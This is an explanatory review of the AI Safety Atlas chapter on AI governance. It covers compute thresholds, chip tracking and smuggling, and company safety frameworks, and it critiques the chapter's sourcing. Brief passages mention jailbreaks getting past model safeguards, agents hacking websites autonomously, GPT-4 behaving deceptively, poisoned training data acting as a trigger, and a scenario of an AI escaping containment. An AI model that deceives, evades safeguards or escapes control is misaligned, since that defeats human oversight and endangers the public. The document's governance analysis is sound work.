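# The AI Safety Atlas chapter on governance: compute, companies, nations and international regimes

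## What the chapter is and how its argument runs

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and proposed ways to reduce them, published by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris. Its nine chapters start with what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, and end with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The fourth chapter covers governance, meaning the company policies, laws and international agreements that shape how firms build and release AI. It argues that ordinary technology regulation fits AI badly and that computing power, or "compute", is the best place to intervene. It then discusses what companies, states and international bodies can each do.

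CeSIA was founded in March 2024 and grew out of its founders' teaching. They ran AI safety bootcamps and a course at the École normale supérieure (ENS), and the textbook began as an adaptation of that course. CeSIA also advised the French government on a national AI evaluation laboratory and took part in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so the chapter describes some rules that its publisher helped draft.

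According to *AI Safety Atlas*, the team's later funding appeal on Manifund, Ryan Kidd, a grant-maker on that platform, and Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, paid for the first six months of work on the book. One person was then working on it full time. Kidd explained his grant on Manifund and advised the team to find editors with experience in AI governance. Charles Martinet, who signed both versions of the governance chapter, has that background. He heads policy at CeSIA and used to work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group whose papers are cited throughout the chapter.

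The Manifund appeal also lists the courses that use the book, which together have 460 to 480 students a year: the ML4Good bootcamps (250), ENS Ulm and Paris-Saclay (about 100), the AI Safety Collab (about 80) and a group at the University of British Columbia (30 to 50). The team describes this adoption as largely organic. That seems fair for the British Columbia group, but CeSIA created ML4Good, and its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, taught the ENS course, so about three quarters of the students come from programmes with ties to CeSIA. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, the project's front page, names the same programmes and adds praise from users. Readers' comments on the appeal are also warm, but they concern the whole book or its other chapters. The most useful comes from Alejandro Acelas, who liked a talk on the risks chapter but objected that it presented a study of language models and pathogens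 without mentioning that the models' plans contained critical failures. Some claims in the governance chapter also match their sources only loosely.

### Two versions

Martinet wrote the first version, *Chapter 04*, alone. It is dated 10 December 2024 and has an estimated reading time of 119 minutes. Martinet, Grey and Cizem rewrote it in 2025 as *Chapter 4*. The new version describes OpenAI's restructuring of May 2025 as past and some EU duties due on 2 August 2025 as still to come, so they probably finished most of the text between those dates.

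CeSIA's public copy on GitHub, a code-hosting site, still showed the first version in September 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025) listed the project's main website as active in July 2026, but that directory entry doesn't record which version of the chapter the site serves, so a student could easily be reading either one.

The second version adds material on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own most advanced models before any public release, and a section on limits and trade-offs that apply to every kind of governance. It moves the accounts of EU and US law from the body to an appendix, which also covers China. It drops the walk-throughs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies and the section on coordinated pausing, in which companies would agree to halt together. Some of the removed material was out of date, such as the first version's statement,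 still there in December 2024, that Claude 2 was Anthropic's most advanced model.

The rewrite also dropped, without replacing it, Martinet's explanation of what governance does (it gives visibility into AI development and enforces rules) and which tools it can use, from disclosure duties to tax breaks. In the new appendix, Martinet and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI, but in the body they still describe the order's reporting duty in the present tense.

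### The argument

Martinet and colleagues take their definition of AI governance from Matthijs Maas (2022). He defines it as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI, "in ways that positively shape societal outcomes". The definition covers both a research field and a practice. Read strictly, it also requires good outcomes, so a harmful AI law wouldn't count as governance.

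Within AI governance, the chapter focuses on frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It leaves out military AI on the grounds that it raises separate issues. Military AI is hard to exclude completely, and the chapter doesn't quite do so. It later names national security as a driver of the race between states, draws lessons from nuclear arms control, and includes autonomous weapons among the things states could agree to cap.

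According to the chapter, ordinary technology regulation assumes that regulators can predict how people will use a technology, control how it develops, and write rules for particular uses. Drug regulators, for instance, approve a medicine for a stated purpose after clinical trials. To show why this approach breaks down for AI, the chapter looks at AI through three lenses, which it credits to Allan Dafoe (2022) and Ben Buchanan (2020).

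As a general-purpose technology, AI resembles electricity in changing many sectors at once, so a regulator for medical devices and a regulator for cars each see only part of a system that can both diagnose disease and drive. As an information technology, it produces new text, images and voices at a scale that older rules on privacy and security did not foresee. As an intelligence technology, it may find ways around the controls that people put on it. The AI Safety Atlas calls this last challenge unprecedented in technology regulation, and it distinguishes AI from other technologies more than the first two do. AI's generality alone doesn't show that rules for particular sectors and uses will fail. If anything, the comparison with electricity suggests the opposite, since governments have mostly dealt with electricity and computers through such rules.

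From the lenses the authors move to three problems, which they take from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Markus Anderljung and colleagues.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Models pick up abilities that nobody designed. GPT-3 turned out to do simple arithmetic, and some measured abilities jump suddenly as models grow. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they cannot guarantee that none is there.
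- **Deployment safety.** After release, users find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past a model's safeguards, or turn a helpful model to harmful work. The authors' example is a set of experiments in which language-model agents hacked websites on their own. Agents that use tools and pursue goals over long periods make this harder to foresee.
- **Proliferation.** A trained model is a file of numbers. Thieves can steal it, insiders can leak it, and competitors can reproduce it within months. By a technique called distillation, outsiders can even train a copycat model on the answers of one they can only query.

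Martinet also explained how the problems make one another worse, though the second version drops this explanation. If developers don't know what a model can do, they can't make its release safe. If a released model has many uses, each leaked copy matters more. And the more people hold copies, the more likely one of them is to discover an ability the developer missed.

The chapter derives the problems from the lenses quickly, saying only that AI's mixed nature "gives rise to" them. But the problems can stand without that derivation, and the next step of the argument depends on them. If nobody can reliably foresee a model's abilities, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread, then rules that apply only after release come too late. Governance has to act earlier, on something in the development process. The chapter calls this a governance target and sets three tests for a good one.

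A governance target is measurable if regulators can track and verify what is happening, controllable if there is a practical way to influence it, and meaningful if it shapes what AI systems can do and how risky they are. Rules about user interfaces, for example, would be easy to write but would not be meaningful in this sense. According to the chapter, compute meets all three criteria.

The chapter applies the tests to only one other target, data. It treats data as clearly meaningful, because training data shapes both a model's abilities and its behaviour. For example, technical documents about biological weapons in a training set could produce a model that helps to make them. Data is harder to measure. Its quantity is easy to count, but its quality and content are hard to judge, and copies are hard to track. Control is harder still, since one person's use of a dataset takes nothing away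 from anyone else's and copying it costs almost nothing. The chapter describes controls as somewhat promising at the point where companies first collect data or first train a large model. It also lists problems that data rules would need to address, including poisoned data that makes a model misbehave only under chosen conditions, missing records of where data came from, and the rights of the people who created it. Even with restrictions, developers might turn to synthetic data, and dangerous abilities might emerge from innocuous material. The second version therefore moves data to an appendix.

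This treatment of data is sensible as far as it goes, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards compute because of how Martinet and colleagues explain the tests. They illustrate measurability with counts of computing operations, controllability with the chip supply chain, and meaningfulness with compute and data. They list safety frameworks and deployment controls as promising targets but don't assess them against the tests. They also don't consider whether a target will stay meaningful as the technology changes, or what burdens controlling it would impose.

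The chapter also describes five systemic challenges. The first is racing. Developers and states face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from caution but whoever slows down alone loses ground. The second is proliferation, which the chapter discusses earlier but now traces through more channels, including researchers who change employers and hardware that keeps getting cheaper. The third is uncertainty, since forecasters have often misjudged progress and experts' estimates of existential risk differ by orders of magnitude. The fourth is accountability. The chapter estimates that the heads of perhaps five companies and officials in three governments largely decide how frontier AI develops. It places nearly all of that development in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which is odd because it elsewhere uses the Chinese model DeepSeek r1 as an example of recent progress.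 The fifth is the distribution of power and wealth, since AI may favour owners over workers and leave countries without their own AI industry dependent on those that have one.

### The sources behind it

The second version of the chapter relies heavily on a few works. It cites *Frontier AI Regulation* most often, 14 times. A survey of AI regulation by Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, has 12 citations, nine of them in the appendix on the EU, the US and China. Jonas Schuett's paper on lines of defence inside AI companies has nine. Two papers on compute have eight each, one by Girish Sastry and colleagues and one by Lennart Heim and colleagues on cloud providers.

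Anderljung, Schuett, Heim and Martinet have all worked at GovAI. The papers are serious and mostly the right ones for the subject, but they come from a small circle whose members tend to share a focus on catastrophic risk and an interest in compute. That helps to explain why compute looks like the natural answer. The sourcing on law is weaker, because the second version does not cite the text of the EU's AI Act, any US executive order or any Chinese regulation, and readers learn about the law through other people's summaries. Sceptics get little space. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, are cited to show how widely experts disagree.

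Several citations don't support the sentences they follow, because the dates rule it out:

- Martinet and colleagues state that Anthropic's safety policy of 2023 influenced the compute thresholds in that year's US executive order. They cite Schuett's paper, which first appeared in December 2022, before either document existed.
- For the achievements of the British and American AI safety institutes, which the two governments announced in 2023, they cite a text by Dafoe from 2020.
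- For the claim that AI had moved on by the time regulators responded in 2024, they cite a paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues that first appeared in July 2023.

The claim about Anthropic's policy matters most because it is historical and the chapter offers no other evidence for it. The policy came only about six weeks before the order. It could have influenced the order in that time, but a source is needed to show that it did.

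Other links don't lead to the source their labels name. Four labelled "Dafoe, 2023" lead to a paper on international institutions by Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), including Dafoe, although the four passages are about national regulation. Three more with the same label lead to GovAI's research agenda. Three labelled "Shevlane et al., 2023" lead to a 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the chapter elsewhere credits to Barnett. "Woodside, 2024" and "Wei et al., 2022" lead to the same paper. Two links in the conclusion are dead. One of them should lead to the International AI Safety Report, which the chapter cites to support its claim that humanity already has the tools and knowledge for effective governance.

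None of this undermines the argument about the three problems, which the chapter credits correctly. But it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, which says that whether the world needs comprehensive governance is no longer the question because "the evidence presented throughout this chapter makes that case definitively". The chapter's own discussion of uncertainty warns that acting too early could produce misguided policies that stifle useful work or miss the real risks. The chapter describes what a comprehensive regime would contain (safety standards, visibility for regulators and enforcement) only in an appendix, and only for a single country. It never compares such a regime with a lighter one. Its evidence makes a good case that existing rules leave gaps and that waiting has drawbacks, but the chapter doesn't settle how much governance should fill those gaps.

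## Compute as the point of intervention

A trained model is easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the top open models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove this to a rival government. Chips are harder to duplicate, because a factory has to make each one, and each can be in only one place at a time. A government that wants to control a dangerous model therefore has its best chance before training ends, while the developer still needs thousands of chips.

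Martinet and colleagues prefer compute for this reason and because they think it passes their three tests for a governance target. They propose to track chips through the supply chain, build controls into them, detect large training runs, and set thresholds backed by checks on cloud customers. The chapter gives only a rough idea of which of these tools exist, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are among the least mature.

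### Tracking chips, and losing track of them

Manufacturers make AI chips by slicing refined silicon into wafers and processing them in hundreds of steps. A few companies dominate the later stages. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of those chips, and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the ones that train AI. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced-generation chips in 2023. A government that watched these companies could count nearly all new AI chips as they entered the market.

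The chapter says NVIDIA has about 80% of the market for AI training GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip), and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 65% of the cloud computing market. Both figures come from a single 2024 article on Nasdaq's website and are best read as rough figures for that year. The 80% leaves out AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's own designs, and the 65% covers all cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with training AI. The broader claim that AI computing power is concentrated has better support. Barnett, using data up to April 2026, finds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of it.

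Export controls are the main way governments use this concentration today. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, and controls also cover chipmaking equipment such as ASML's machines. Martinet and colleagues cite the controls as proof that authorities need to deal with only a few companies. That is true of the first sale, but much less true of what happens afterwards.

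On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced NVIDIA chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), and the senators' investigation continues. Part of his explanation was that NVIDIA sells chips to computer companies, which assemble them with other firms' parts (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). The company that is easiest to regulate may therefore not know where its chips end up. Barnett similarly concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

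The amounts diverted to China may be large. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that a technology company's co-founder had been charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips there. Barnett also cites a May 2026 Reuters report that the US government had loosened its policy by clearing sales of the H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, to ten Chinese firms. US politicians now openly disagree about how strict the controls should be. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Trump on the subject during the September summit.

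Developers can also get around the controls by using chips remotely, without moving them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Customs officers and devices that report a chip's location can't detect this, because the chip is at its declared location. Only the company renting out the chip is in a position to notice who is using it.

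### Controls built into chips

The chapter's most practical proposal for smuggled hardware is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. For instance, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari also reports that NVIDIA's H100 chip already has secure hardware that could sign the replies, and rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research.

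Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It was still a bill in November 2026, when negotiators were considering it for the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be a location check or "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners can move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrive unless inspections are random or at very short notice. The objection is fair, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

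The chip industry appears to have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, who said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures but never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

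The chapter's other on-chip controls are further off. Usage limits would make a chip stop after a set number of operations unless its owner held a valid licence. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each count down an allowance and shut off part of the chip's logic when it runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

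Secure logs would record what a chip has done in a form its owner can't alter. Yonadav Shavit proposes that the chip regularly save a cryptographic fingerprint of the model during training. Inspectors would later sample chips and ask the developer for a training record that matches the fingerprints. No protocol yet exists for checking the match securely and efficiently.

Martinet and colleagues find it encouraging that some chips already have basic monitoring, and they cite Intel's Software Guard Extensions, a secure area inside ordinary processors, as a precedent. Ansari describes weaknesses in both. The H100 counts its own operations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's secure areas. A control that works with a cooperative cloud company could therefore fail against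 a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

### Detecting training runs

According to the chapter, the most reliable sign of a large training run is its electricity use, which is often hundreds of megawatts. Other signs are the pattern of network traffic between chips, purchase and shipping records, heat from cooling systems, and new substations. Much of this information already exists. Utilities meter data centres, and cloud companies log how many chips each customer uses and for how long for billing purposes.

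It is harder to tell AI training apart from other heavy computing. Climate simulations also use a lot of power for a long time, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Adding data from inside the data centre helps, and software trained on such data identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to hide, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software detects a training run that a developer has disguised as something else.

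Detection also works best for the biggest runs. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the power the chapter describes, and it would hardly stand out among a city's electricity customers.

### Thresholds and checks on customers

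A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a floating-point operation, or single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

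Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 10,000 of them would have taken about 20 weeks to train Llama. In practice it would have taken longer, because chips never reach their rated speed in real training.

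The result is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The order required companies to report to the government any training runs above its threshold, how they protected the weights, and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement described in the chapter's main text no longer exists.

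The EU's threshold is also less rigid than the chapter suggests. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk and, if the Commission agrees, avoid the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

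Thresholds depend on honest reporting of compute, and Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent way to check it. The chapter proposes a know-your-customer (KYC) rule like those for banks. Cloud companies would verify who their large customers are and how they plan to use the chips, keep records, and report suspicious use. In a version by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, the cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This could catch some of the remote use that worries the Senate, but a customer could still split the work between several cloud companies or buy its own chips.

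Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute are still mostly proposals. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes the Commerce Department's rule as only proposed, though Ansari treats the 2023 order as having already imposed identity checks on foreign customers. Similar provisions were in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Both the rule and the bill used compute thresholds to decide which customers to check, so they would have become outdated along with the thresholds.

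### How a threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold gradually loses its meaning as developers learn to do more with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from 231 models that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about 28 months.

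Newer estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post, Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall every year, a figure that also covers the later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates still higher rates by looking at which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of ability with the least compute.

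| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 2.7× | 28 months |
| Epoch AI | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |

The AI Act took effect in August 2024. If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train then, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 10²⁴ FLOP by the 2024 estimate, or about 5 × 10²² by Ho's newer one. About 250 A100s running at their rated speed could do the smaller computation in a week.

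These rates are very uncertain. Ho says that public data on training compute is thin and that one of Ho's papers may have overstated progress by as much as nine times. Small operators may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to a few changes that help mainly in large training runs. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, it finds that ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of just 20. That would make hidden clusters less worrying, but the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models are an extrapolation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that restricting compute would slow these gains, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

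The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only a handful of models above the EU's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while still missing efficient models with the capabilities that originally worried lawmakers. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second. The Commission can change it without a full vote of the European Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025), but it would have to decide which problem matters more.

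### What thresholds miss

The chapter warns that a model can become more capable by using more compute when it runs, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to run-time compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that counting run-time compute toward a threshold would be hard because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The gains from extra run-time compute are limited, though, since an older model given 100,000 times as much may not be able to use most of it. Very heavy use also needs a large cluster, which regulators may already be watching.

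The AI Act's recitals count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards a model's total training compute if they happen before release. Martinet and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that current frameworks ignore improvements made after the main training run. The paper they cite is from 2023, before the Act existed. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the total, because in 2024 it usually added only about 1%. Reasoning models have since made later training more important, but Ho finds too little public data to measure by how much.

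Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models. A model trained on biological data could be dangerous at a fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP. The US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and at least one model had probably crossed it by July 2024. That threshold ended with the order, and the EU's doesn't replace it because the EU's applies only to general-purpose models.

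The chapter's assessment of distributed training, in which developers split a run between distant sites, has become outdated faster. It reports that the method hasn't caught up with training in one place, which is still true at the frontier. But Barnett cites a March 2026 paper describing a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers and companies trained together over the internet. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that capable adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

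The last limit the chapter discusses is the concentration of power. Compute controls work best when a few companies own the chips, and they can help keep ownership concentrated. The chapter mentions companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards the cloud, which would make chips easier to track but leave universities and start-ups more dependent on the largest technology companies. This is one of the clearest examples of compute governance being what GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* calls a "double-edged sword".

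### Whether a crude filter is good enough

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that thresholds as governments now use them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The chapter cites the essay only for the milder point that thresholds need regular updates. Hooker argues that lawmakers never justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that vague rules for counting FLOP make evasion easier. The essay's best-known evidence, which the chapter repeats, is that small models often beat much larger ones, as when Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters, not compute, and training a small model on far more text can make up much of the difference in FLOP.

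Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. Compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risk, but each of these predictions is imprecise, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They defend its use because a regulator can estimate it cheaply before training starts, without seeing inside the model. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative but need a finished model. They would therefore use compute only to decide which models to examine further, and base most of the safeguards on the results of that examination. The EU similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms once they have 45 million users.

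Hooker proposes instead a threshold adjusted each year to cover a top percentile of new models, using an index of several measures rather than compute alone. This would stop the list of regulated models from growing without limit. But a developer might not know before training whether its model would be in the top group. And if frontier models use more compute while a dangerous ability comes to require less, a threshold based on a compute percentile would miss even more of the efficient models than a fixed threshold does.

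Heim and Koessler have the better argument on the narrow question of where regulators should look first, and the chapter reaches the same conclusion, ending its compute section with thresholds as an initial screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and adds that policymakers should be ready to replace the metric itself. But accepting compute as a screen weakens the chapter's original case for it, which was that governments must act before training ends. A duty to notify only gives officials a chance to decide whether to stop a training run, and they would still need evidence about the model and the legal power to intervene.

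## What companies can do for themselves

A company usually learns what its new model can do before anyone else, including regulators, and it decides how to train the model and when to release it. Martinet and colleagues conclude that companies can respond to a dangerous ability faster than governments can. They write that when OpenAI discovered that GPT-4 could behave deceptively, it could change the training immediately, while a regulator would have needed months or years. They link this example to a review of risk-assessment techniques from other industries, which is an odd source for a claim about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, but it is still plausible that companies can generally respond faster.

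The AI Safety Atlas chapter argues against relying on companies because the people who run them are under commercial pressure. Frontier developers have to raise billions of dollars and keep up with rivals, nobody can force them to follow a policy they wrote themselves, and employees with concerns may have good personal reasons to keep quiet. So a company that could stop a release within a day might still choose not to.

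### Who has the authority to stop a release

A company's internal governance depends on whether the safety team can delay a release, whether executives can overrule the team, and whether the board has the last word. The chapter describes three levels of oversight. The board makes the final decision on risky releases, sometimes with advice from an ethics board. Executives such as a chief risk officer allocate money and staff. Technical teams test models and recommend safeguards. The chapter confusingly puts internal auditors in this last group, although their job is to check the group's work.

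The first version gives OpenAI as an example. A "Preparedness" team studies the risks, an advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders and board decide. Martinet asks whether the Preparedness team can delay or veto a project, but doesn't find an answer.

The second version says that the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as saying that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. On his reading, the trust takes over only once enough founders have left. He also doubts that the trust is an AI safety body at all, though it looks to him like a good governance body in other respects.

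### Inside a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger specific safeguards or a halt. It starts with capability thresholds, which might cover helping someone make a biological weapon, finding unknown software flaws automatically, or speeding up AI research beyond what people can oversee. The chapter's first version quotes an OpenAI threshold that a model would reach if it meaningfully helped someone who had taken only an introductory university course in the relevant subject to create a biological or similar threat.

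The company then has to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Most frameworks call for tests during training, before release and afterwards, with extra tests when a model's abilities increase significantly. Testers are supposed to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that misses abilities can make the model look safer than it is.

If the model has reached a threshold, the company must tighten its safeguards. It protects the weights with measures such as encryption and restricted access, to keep anyone from stealing the model and running it elsewhere. If the safeguards aren't ready, most frameworks call for halting development or release. To make sure all this happens, Anthropic has a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and frameworks provide for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

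Martinet lists several weaknesses in the first version, including vague wording, thresholds that some critics consider too high, and a focus on one model at a time that could miss dangers from several systems interacting. Anthropic's policy also had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a "rogue state" developing AI recklessly, but Martinet points out that it was unclear who would decide that such an emergency existed.

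At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt safety frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they must keep risks below thresholds set in advance and give the responsible staff "sufficient resources". The chapter says 12 companies had published policies by March 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation group METR, gives the same number but notes that four more companies had since made the pledge, so the fairer comparison is 12 out of 20.

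The promises to halt have since become more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise, made in its 2023 policy, to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its share-sale documents that it will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Google DeepMind, however, tightened its framework in one respect in September 2025 by extending safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

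These changes matter more than the number of published policies. A company can now have a complete framework and still keep training because its competitors do.

### One model and three lines of defence

To put a framework into practice, the chapter recommends the "three lines of defence", a way of organising risk management that other industries already use. The chapter's first version shows how the three lines would apply to an imaginary language model.

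Researchers, the first line, notice that their new model is unexpectedly good at logical reasoning and tell the safety team, which belongs to the second line, the risk and compliance staff. The safety team tests the model, finds that releasing it unchanged would be risky, and works with the researchers to restrict the model's outputs. It also informs internal audit, the third line, which examines how the company detects and handles unexpected abilities in general. The auditors report to the board, so they can raise problems even when executives don't want them raised.

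Everyone in this example cooperates. The arrangement would be less likely to work if the researchers missed the ability, or if the executives refused the safety team's request for a delay. The auditors could then tell the board, but that would help only if the board put safety ahead of the launch.

Suppose the company releases the model and users find a way to use its reasoning to plan cyberattacks. The company then needs what the chapter calls deployment corrections, an idea from a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien and colleagues. Monitoring alerts a trained response team, which can restrict access or return users to an earlier, safer version. The user agreement should already allow this, so that customers can't claim the company broke its contract. In the worst case, the company withdraws or destroys the model. These corrections work only if the company runs the model on its own servers and nobody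 else has the weights.

### Estimating the risk

The chapter also borrows methods for assessing risks in advance. Companies can write out future scenarios, trace the possible causes of a failure in a "fishbone" diagram, map how their decisions affect one another, or question experts in several rounds (the Delphi technique).

Bow tie analysis, the fifth method, puts a hazardous event in the middle of a diagram, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Martinet's example is losing control of an AI system, which might result from poor containment and might lead to unintended changes around the world. Analysts add controls to each path. They might isolate the test computers from the internet to make an escape less likely (on the left), and prepare a way to cancel the system's passwords quickly to limit the damage after an escape (on the right). The finished diagram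 shows which paths have no control and where several controls depend on the same equipment or person. But it includes only the causes that somebody thought of, which is a serious limitation when the main worry is abilities that nobody expected.

None of these methods establishes how much risk is acceptable for a company. The chapter suggests borrowing limits from other dangerous industries, which typically tolerate an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion. The first version applies these figures to events that kill at least 1,000 people, but the second version omits this, so readers can't tell what the probability refers to.

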